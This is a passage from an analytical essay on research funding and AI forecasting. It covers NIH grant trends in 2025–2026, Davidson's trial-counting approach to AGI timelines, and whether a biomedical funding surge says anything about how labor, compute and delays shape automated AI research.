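| Early-stage | 1,423 | 1,144 | −20% | 26.1% → 18.9% |
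| New to major NIH grants, but past ten years | 1,130 | 761 | −33% | 15.8% → 10.0% |
| About to lose all NIH funding | 1,907 | 1,475 | −23% | 23.9% → 16.9% |
| Established | 3,260 | 2,505 | −23% | 27.3% → 19.6% |

The number of early-stage investigators had already fallen from 1,587 in 2023, when 29.8% of applicants in that group won funding. But they did slightly better than the other groups in 2025, perhaps because the NIH gives them priority. Newcomers who had taken more than ten years to reach this point were hit hardest, and long waits for a first grant tend to enlarge that group.

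Much of the damage reversed in fiscal 2026. The NIH (2026) announced in October that it had funded a record 1,648 early-stage investigators. This was 44% more than in 2025 but only 2% more than the 1,609 funded in 2022. If as many people applied as in 2025, about 27% succeeded, still below the 2023 rate.

The number of new and renewed grants of all kinds also recovered. According to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), it fell by 19% in 2025 but was only 2% below its 2024 level in 2026. As in the example, a deep first-year drop was followed by a near recovery, but at about half the size. Congress also helped by limiting up-front funding in 2026 to the 2025 amount. Grants paid in full up front made up 10% of new and renewed research project grants in 2024, 25% in 2025 and 22% in 2026.

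The total number of grants the NIH paid kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. The decline is partly due to how grants are counted, because a project that received all its money in 2025 does not appear as an award in 2026 even though the work continues. It also reflects a real loss of projects, since those the NIH turned down in 2025 have no second-year award in 2026.

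The end of the doubling would have been gentler if the NIH had always paid for each grant in full at the start. New awards would have risen and fallen in proportion to the budget, because the agency would not have owed instalments on earlier grants in 2004. Switching to this system requires either extra money or a year or two of fewer awards. Berg suspected that the upfront-payment policy was a pretext for shrinking outside research, because the administration proposed it together with a budget cut of about 40%.

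Congress has not accepted cuts on that scale. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $27.5 billion for the NIH, while the House proposed $48 billion and the Senate $48.7 billion, according to Metaculus' *Research Agencies Outlook* (2025). The NIH awarded $35.2 billion in outside grants that year, about as much as in 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its fiscal 2027 bill for the NIH and other health agencies on November 16. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation found in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the Senate would keep most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels, despite a request for deep cuts. Negotiations continue, and temporary funding runs out on December 11, 2026. Berg estimates that research prices rise by about 2.7% a year, so a flat budget would again buy less research than the previous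 year's.

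## How AGI forecasts count researcher-years

Some forecasts of AGI treat past research as a series of failed attempts and use the number of failures to estimate how likely the next attempt is to succeed. The estimate depends on whether an attempt is defined as a calendar year or as an amount of research effort. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains this choice most clearly.

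### Three definitions of a trial

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that AGI does not exist yet. The person treats the effort as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and lowers the estimate of that chance after every failure. In the simplest version,

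chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n),

where 1/N is the chance the forecaster gave the very first trial and n is the number of failures since. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is then

m ÷ (N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central choice of N for calendar years was 300, based on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of AGI in the 16 years to the end of 2036 was 16 ÷ 379, or about 4%. Davidson then repeated the calculation with two other units.

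| Unit | One trial | Central estimate in 2021 for AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | One year of research | 4% |
| Researcher-year | A 1% increase in all researcher-years so far | 8% |
| Compute | A 1% increase in the most computation used to develop any AI system | 15% |

These estimates are now of historical interest because they exclude, by design, evidence about what AI systems can do. They still show how much the unit matters, since switching from calendar years to researcher-years doubled the forecast with no new evidence about how hard AGI is to build. The compute figure is harder to compare because it was about 10% until Davidson gave half the weight to a much later starting date. It also depends on the assumption that more computation is a main cause of progress, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out.

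The researcher-year forecast is higher because AI research had grown unusually fast. Davidson took 4.3% a year as typical growth for a research field and set the chance per trial so that both units would give the same forecast for a typical field. AI research had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. That gives 160 failed trials by 2020 and 40 more trials by 2036, for a forecast of 40 ÷ (299 + 160 + 40), or 8%. Faster growth also adds past failures, so the forecast rises by less than two and a half times.

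The 11% is the growth rate of peer-reviewed AI papers, which Davidson used because no source directly reported how fast the number of researchers had grown. Other sources suggested growth rates from 3% to 21%, which would put the forecast between about 3% and 11%. Papers and researchers grew at different rates during the NIH doubling, which is a reason for caution about using one to estimate the other.

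Davidson also considered treating each researcher-year as a trial, but rejected it. In an exponentially growing field, the number of trials per year would keep accelerating, so even after 1,000 years of failure, the forecaster would be as confident as ever of success in the next year. When trials are instead defined as percentage increases in total researcher-years, each researcher-year counts for less as the total grows.

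### The growth model behind the researcher-year

The researcher-year unit comes from a standard economic model of technological progress:

change in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers at work, and the constant δ converts their effort into progress. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.41 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating. Past discoveries make new ones easier if the exponent φ is above 0 and harder if it is below 0.

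Davidson set λ to 1, and assumed that φ is less than 1 because the number of researchers grew exponentially for much of the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1, the growing number of researchers should have made technology improve faster and faster.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and adding up over time gives

A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × (sum of L^λ over all past years).

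When λ is 1, the sum is the total number of researcher-years so far, so each 1% increase in that total raises A by a fixed percentage (2.01% if φ is 0.5). Davidson also assumed that each 1% improvement in A has the same chance of producing AGI. Together, these assumptions imply that each 1% increase in total researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as any other.

Forecasters have since moved away from counting trials. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses yearly figures for human labor and computation, each with its own exponent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one area of research speeds up others.

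The exponent λ remains common in this work, under names such as "stepping on toes" in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to labor and computation combined, so its value there does not describe the effect of hiring alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.40 for AI software, and a value above 1 would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

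### When λ makes no difference

In a footnote to the version that Open Philanthropy first published, Davidson wrote that a λ below 1 would not change the researcher-year results. The forecast depends on how much faster AI advances than a typical field, and a lower λ slows both in the same way.

This is correct when growth is steady. If the workforce grows at a constant rate g, technology eventually grows at λg ÷ (1 − φ). Dividing AI's rate by the typical field's rate cancels λ and φ and leaves 11% ÷ 4.3%, the same ratio of about 2.5.

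But the 8% forecast depends on λ being the same in AI as in other fields. If λ were 0.5 in AI and 1 elsewhere, AI would advance only about one and a quarter times as fast as a typical field, and the forecast would fall to about 5%.

The cancellation also fails after a sudden expansion. Suppose a typical field, growing by 4.3% a year, doubles its workforce overnight and then continues to grow at the same rate. The table shows its progress in typical years. A typical year is the progress the field would have made in a year without the doubling.

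| Time since the doubling | Progress without it | Progress if λ = 1 | Progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 5.0 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| 16 years | 16.0 | 25.4 | 21.3 |

Over the first five years, the doubling adds 4.1 typical years of progress if λ is 1 but only 1.9 if λ is 0.5. The gap widens for about 25 years, then starts to close. In the long run the doubling adds about 16 typical years whatever λ is, because a typical field would have taken 16 years to double its workforce. Davidson's argument therefore holds for steady growth and for the distant future, but not for the first few decades after a surge.

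A change in the growth rate matters less than a jump in the size of the workforce. In another footnote, Davidson considered a field that grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterward. The total number of researcher-years at first grows more slowly than the workforce, because it includes all the years when the field was smaller. The 16 years to 2036 then contain about 52 typical years of progress if λ is 1, which would give a forecast of about 10.0%, and about 48 if λ is 0.5, which would give about 9.3%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the other inputs.

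Steady growth also makes λ hard to measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate for the whole economy in which λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3.1, but uses 0.75 and 2.4 in its own calculations. Steady growth depends only on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which is 0.32 for the first pair and 0.31 for the second, so researchers cannot tell from decades of steady growth which pair is right. A sudden expansion like the NIH doubling could help, but only if researchers can separate the effect of λ from the effect of delay.

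### Counting a surge in trials

Suppose a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years and has 10 researchers at work. When a trial is a 1% increase in the total, the number of trials in a year is approximately

trials = 100 × ln(total after ÷ total before).

The total rises from 100 to 110, which counts as 9.5 trials. If the workforce and the total both grow by 10% a year, each later year also counts as 9.5 trials.

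If the field doubles its staff to 20, the total reaches 120 and the year contains 18.2 trials. This is slightly less than double, because each 1% increase takes more work as the total grows. If λ is 0.5, the 20 researchers achieve as much as 14.1 would if progress were proportional to staff, so the year contains 13.2 trials.

If the field's budget doubles instead, its staff may grow much less. During the NIH doubling, each 1% rise in real funding went with a rise of roughly 0.2% to 0.3% in the number of academic researchers. At the lower figure, doubling the budget would add about 15% to the number of researchers (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

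| Change | Effective researcher-years added | Researcher-year trials | Calendar-year trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| Staff doubles, λ = 1 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 1 |
| Staff doubles, λ = 0.5 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 1 |
| Budget doubles and staff grows 15%, λ = 1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Budget doubles and staff grows 15%, λ = 0.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 1 |

A forecaster who assumed that staff doubled along with the budget would add 8.7 trials to the year's count. If λ is 1, the correct number is 1.4, so the forecaster would overstate the increase about sixfold.

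The rows with λ = 0.5 discount only the new researchers. A stricter calculation would apply the exponent to past years too, which would roughly halve the counts in those rows. The forecaster would then have to double the chance of success per trial, so the surge would change the forecast by almost the same amount.

### Money, crowding and delay

A surge in funding can produce less progress than its size suggests for three separate reasons. The money may not pay for many more researchers, the added researchers may hinder each other's work, and their work may take years to have an effect.

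Weak hiring matters only when a forecaster starts from budgets, because a count of researchers already leaves out scientists who were never hired. It is therefore a reason to measure research effort in researcher-years rather than dollars, but not a reason to use calendar years instead.

λ describes crowding, which affects the choice of unit. Each researcher-year counts in full when λ is 1, while at 0 the number of researchers makes no difference and only elapsed time matters, much as in a calendar count. For values in between, the natural unit is a researcher-year that counts for less when more people are working at once.

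An appendix to Davidson's report acknowledges that the researcher-year unit omits the benefit of spreading research over time. Ten people working for ten years and 100 people working for one year each supply 100 researcher-years. With λ at 0.5, the ten-year effort is worth about three times as much, since 10 × √10 is about 31.6 and √100 is 10.

Even a low λ may overstate how much a very large workforce can speed up research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that with any fixed λ above 0, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose engineers must design, build and test one improvement before they can start on the next. No number of extra engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. With λ at 0.5, however, the growth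 model implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do a year's work in those ten minutes.

Trammell proposes that useful effort is limited by either the researchers or the tools for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. If so, λ could be close to 1 in a small field and fall toward 0 as the field outgrows those tools. An estimate of λ from a modest expansion might then be badly wrong for a very large one.

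### Why λ cannot stand in for delay

A fixed λ gives a doubled workforce the same boost in its first year as in its tenth. With delays, the boost starts small and grows as new students learn to run experiments and laboratories finish moving in. A fixed λ also makes the boost disappear as soon as the surge ends, although research begun during the surge may still be producing results.

Delay and λ also have different effects when the research workforce grows at a steady rate. Halving λ halves the technology's growth rate, but a delay does not change it. If this year's progress depends on the researchers who were at work four years ago, the relevant workforce is smaller than today's but grows at the same rate.

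A simple way to include delay is to replace the number of researchers with a running average:

E this year = 0.75 × E last year + 0.25 × L this year.

Effective effort, E, moves a quarter of the way toward the current workforce, L, each year, so the average lag is three years. The 0.25 is an illustration, not an estimate from NIH data. To allow for crowding as well, a forecaster can use E^λ in place of L^λ in the growth model.

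The next table follows a field that had 10 researchers for many years, doubles to 20 for five years and then returns to 10.

| Year | Researchers | Effort if λ = 0.5, no delay | Effort with delay, λ = 1 | λ needed to match the delayed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14.1 | 12.5 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 20 | 14.1 | 15.8 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 20 | 14.1 | 17.6 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 10 | 10.0 | 15.7 | None |
| 8 | 10 | 10.0 | 13.2 | None |

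The field has no crowding in the delayed case, but someone who estimated λ from its response would get about 0.3 in the first year and 0.8 in the fifth. In the sixth year no value of λ fits, because the workforce is back to its old size while effective effort is still more than 50% higher.

The surge adds 50 researcher-years. With delay, 27 of them take effect in the first five years and the other 23 afterward. With λ at 0.5 and no delay, the surge adds the equivalent of only 21, and more than half of the extra effort is permanently lost. It might be hard to tell delay from loss in a study that ended after five years.

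The running average assumes that some of the effect arrives immediately. For students who have just started a doctorate, a fixed delay may be more realistic, with no effect for several years and the full effect afterward. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers a fixed delay when AI systems do the research that improves their successors. In the usual equations, progress can become infinitely fast at a finite date if returns to research are high enough. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round of improvement takes a fixed amount of time, however large the improvements are. Lowering λ can also prevent it, but only by reducing the returns to research.

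In the first year or two of a surge, a forecast that counts calendar years may be close to the truth because the newcomers have not yet achieved much. Several years later, counting researcher-years is likely to be more accurate, provided the newcomers are still working. Counting researcher-years with a lag works for both periods and also includes work that produces results after the surge.

In all of these units, staff growth counts only as a cause of progress, but it can also be a result. Davidson noted that rapid growth in the number of AI researchers is evidence that earlier research went well, and that none of the trial definitions uses this evidence. The NIH's budget grew largely because Congress had adopted a round number as a target, so its growth was much weaker evidence about whether biomedicine was close to a breakthrough.

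### Papers and progress toward one goal

During the NIH doubling, the number of papers from universities rose by a little over 0.4% for each 1% increase in the number of researchers. Even if papers measured yearly progress perfectly, this figure would mix the effects of λ and φ, so it is not an estimate of λ alone.

Suppose that λ is 1, so there is no crowding, and that φ is −1, so discoveries get harder as knowledge grows. If the number of researchers rises by 16% and the level of technology by 10%, yearly progress rises by only 5.5% (1.16 ÷ 1.10 = 1.055). Progress therefore rises by 0.36% for each 1% increase in researchers, even though the new researchers are as productive as everyone else. Delay could reduce this figure further.

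Paper counts also combine work on thousands of unrelated questions. If the NIH opened a second set of laboratories to study a different disease, it could double the number of papers without bringing a treatment for the first disease any closer. The new laboratories would rarely duplicate the existing ones' work, so counting papers could make research look easier to do in parallel than it is when everyone is pursuing the same goal. Paper counts can also understate progress, because a field may solve the one problem that had held it back without publishing more papers than before.

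Patents and new drugs are closer to practical results, but counts of them also combine progress toward many goals. More than half of the additional patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced to funding for one disease were for other diseases. This benefits the public, but the total does not show how quickly the money advanced its original purpose. Citation counts measure how many scientists used a finding, but not how much of the remaining work it completed.

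Davidson's trials require a measure of how far a field has come toward a single result. For a malaria vaccine, that measure might be the share of the necessary work that scientists had finished by 1998 and by 2003. Nobody could have calculated that share at the time, because nobody knew how much work remained.

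## Whether the biomedical experience carries over to AI research

Several causes of the NIH doubling's weak early results may not apply to AI research. New scientists took years to train, and the budget stopped growing about when they were ready to work. An AI company can copy a trained model as soon as it has chips to run the copy. But experiments to test new ideas also need chips, so AI research may be short of chips rather than trained researchers.

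### Pay and hiring

Research prices rose only about 6% faster than consumer prices during the doubling, partly because laboratories could recruit postdocs from abroad. The number of academic life scientists grew by about 3% a year over the same period. Leading AI companies have expanded much faster. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organization GovAI puts their staff growth at about 2.3-fold a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

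In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated pay at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For years when a company had published accounts, they divided its staff spending by its number of employees. For other years, they used job postings, salary websites and news reports. Computation became much cheaper relative to pay over the period.

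Their series is less useful for judging how far the boom itself raised pay. For the years based on salary data, they assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay, so the series would not capture a bidding war in shares and bonuses. If pay rose by 50% in a year (an invented figure) while staff grew 2.3-fold, the labor supply formula would give an elasticity of about 2, and two-thirds of the growth in payroll, in logarithms, would have paid for extra staff.

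That elasticity would apply only to a few companies, which can hire from universities, other technology firms and each other. The supply of researchers to the whole field could be much less elastic, as in biomedicine. The staff counts also include people in sales and operations.

### Copies instead of students

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Once a company has trained the underlying model, agents don't need the decade or more that biomedical researchers take to get from starting a doctorate to winning a first R01 grant. Trammell points out that new copies start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment records.

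Companies can therefore expand this kind of labor very quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The figure values usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so it measures how much work the agents do, not how useful the work is.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing the share of the company's research that AI performs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Alan Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, according to which AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

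Chan and colleagues also estimated how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's systems, and that none of the company's capacity goes to customers.

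AI research might escape the NIH's difficulties because its supply of labor can grow much faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort is growing at less than 5% a year and that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could improve AI fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A company can also copy AI agents when it needs more and switch them off when it needs fewer, which avoids the oversupply of researchers that followed the doubling.

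A million copies of one AI model may achieve less than a million different people would. Trammell notes that such copies have similar biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr.

Some delays also remain. A company can copy an existing model at once, but Chan and colleagues report that training a better one can take three months or more. Ord thinks each round of improvement will probably always need some minimum time, because the fastest feedback loops involve only a small part of AI research. If each round brought the same percentage gain, progress would accelerate until the rounds reached their minimum length, then continue at a steady percentage rate.

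### Chips, power and experiment time

Computing power serves as both equipment and labor in automated research. The same chips can run agents, test the agents' ideas or train the next model. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to run fewer experiments if it wants to run more agents.

The supply of AI chips is growing fast. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after an even faster rise in 2023. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run agents grew faster than total computing power in the latest year. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025. Its computing power grew even more, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity, according to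 Epoch AI.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| NIH budget after consumer-price inflation, 1998–2003 | 1.12-fold |
| Academic life scientists with doctorates, 1998–2003 | 1.03-fold |
| Staff at leading AI companies since late 2022 | 2.3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Total AI computing power, latest year | 2.6-fold |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold |
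| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold |

Chip suppliers can sometimes respond within months. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Li and Bye (2026) estimated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. In their calculation, the supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, limits production. Slow data center construction could delay the chips' use.

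Even so, compute may be getting scarcer relative to demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If this raises the price of compute, part of any increase in AI research funding will go to higher prices, as it did at the NIH.

More chips also can't speed up every experiment. Trammell observes that many calculations in an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but finishing a single long experiment sooner may require faster chips.

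Benjamin Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much AI speeds up research in any field, from cancer treatment to software, based on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts larger gains in mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, than in drug development, where experiments are slow and expensive. AI research resembles both kinds of field, because its experiments are digital but the largest ones take months and use many chips.

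### Can more researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute. Their model first combines research compute, K, and labor, L, into a single amount of research effort:

effort = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Labor can largely replace compute when σ is above 1, but each input is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1. Progress then depends on effort^λ, where λ is the parallel-effort exponent.

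The table shows what happens when a company multiplies its research labor by 100 without adding compute, assuming both inputs start at the same level and have equal weight.

| σ | Research effort | Pace of progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0-fold | 1.0-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | 6.0-fold |

If σ were 0.5, research effort could at most double, no matter how many agents the company added. If σ is below 1, automated research on a fixed stock of chips could produce runaway progress only if past discoveries made new ones much easier (φ above 1). But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

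To estimate σ, they assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ%. With 27 yearly observations from the four companies, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make labor a good substitute for compute.

A second version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

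The two versions give different results because the price of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Pay made up a shrinking share of research costs throughout. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting cheaper, such as raw compute, they are probably using it to replace labor. If it is getting more expensive, as large experiments are, they probably can't do without it.

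Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but it did. However, they had no direct figures for research compute and assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Adding training compute therefore comes close to putting the quantity they wanted to explain on both sides of the equation. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in every year, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

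The first estimate also depends on how they calculate compute prices, and another method lowers it to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 would cap what extra labor could achieve. Neither version settles whether compute would hold back automated researchers.

### Returns to research effort in the 2026 models

Chan and colleagues summarize the balance between more researchers and harder problems in a single number:

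r = λ ÷ (1 − φ).

The ratio r determines a technology's growth rate when the workforce grows steadily. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, provided nothing else holds it back. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the 90% intervals for two of the three include values below 1.

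Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a 1 − φ of 1.01. With those values, Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation would make progress ten times as fast after about 17 months. A λ of 0.5 and a 1 − φ of 0.36 would produce the same steady growth, since r would not change, but reaching the tenfold speedup would then take about 44 months. Forecasters therefore need λ to predict how fast progress would accelerate, even if r alone is enough to predict whether it will.

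Tadepalli's model, which does not assume full automation, separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from the amount of work AI does per unit of compute. For progress to keep accelerating, both must improve quickly enough that their returns exceed 1. The returns are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak and come from past AI development.

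The model counts the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for their experiments. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation also leaves out limits on compute and data. Both results therefore show what automated labor could do if experiments did not limit it, and Whitfill and Wu left unresolved whether they would.

Past growth in compute may have inflated the estimates of r as well. Some improvements in algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so they might have achieved little if compute had stayed fixed. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) accepts this but expects the effect to be small, because the size of training runs changes little over a few months and Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress about that often. Data from the companies could test this guess.

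### Evidence from Anthropic

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic could still have used more compute for its largest models.

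Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The modest training figures are consistent with this because they cover only finished models, not the experiments that led to them. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's total compute grew faster than the industry's in 2025. If Anthropic's training runs stayed fairly small, a growing share of its compute may have gone to experiments or customers. Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio of research compute to training compute would then be wrong for Anthropic.

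METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

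METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli illustrates this with a model in which

progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. An analyst who ignored the extra compute would therefore overestimate AI's contribution.

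An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI let engineers work 1.6 times as fast but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the labor, experiments need compute, and some progress comes from larger training runs and more data.

### If the money stopped

Congress sets the NIH's budget every year, while private companies pay for most of the AI boom. Capital spending by the largest cloud computing companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which is growth of more than 50% a year. The companies do not need an annual vote to keep spending, but they have not made a five-year pledge either, and disappointing profits could end the growth with little warning.

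When its budget is flat, the NIH has to cut new awards because it still owes instalments on earlier grants. AI companies, by contrast, can keep using the chips they bought in earlier years. If chip sales had grown 2.5-fold a year and then stayed flat, growth in the total stock of chips would fall from 150% a year to 60% in the first flat year and 38% in the second, ignoring chips that wear out. A collapse in spending would do more damage, because companies also have to pay for staff and electricity, and those that rent chips could lose them.

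A slowdown in compute growth could also slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In the model, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, because investment in compute also improves algorithms. The horizon doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, so halving the growth rate of compute would lengthen the doubling time to about 392 days. The model rules out self-sustaining progress from software alone, so it can't show whether automated researchers would compensate for slower compute growth.

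Even without a slowdown, a single large increase in spending can make the pace of progress look more sustainable than it is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of compute to train one model. If so, gains due later would have arrived early, and the company could not keep increasing its compute at that rate.

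A company that switches off its AI agents keeps the model and the records of their work, but it would still lose the knowledge of any staff it laid off.

### Whether the exponent should come from a funding surge

None of these models uses a λ estimated from a surge in research funding. Whitfill and Wu include λ but leave estimating it to future work. Tadepalli's method can estimate λ only in combination with other quantities. Chan and colleagues' calculation uses a value of 1.40, which was estimated from past AI progress with the number of people publishing papers as the measure of research labor.

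The hiring boom at AI companies affects Tadepalli's results. The return of 1.07 is the growth rate of AI's efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff since late 2022, and the method assumes both rates have been constant. If staff grew more slowly before 2022, progress may not yet reflect the larger workforce, and the true return would be higher. But compute also grew quickly during this period, and some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the extra chips, which would make the true return lower.

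Using the NIH doubling to set λ would be a mistake. The response of biomedical papers to funding reflects how slowly scientists are trained and hired, a delay that copied AI agents avoid, and we can't learn from it how a shortage of chips would affect AI research. A sudden change in the number of researchers could still help measure λ if other inputs stayed the same.

Researchers could deliberately create such a change with AI agents. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on the problem before they begin to duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Repeating the test with different amounts of compute for experiments could also show whether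 crowding or a shortage of compute limits progress. A well-defined problem is probably easier to divide among many agents than open-ended research, so the resulting λ might be too high for AI research as a whole.
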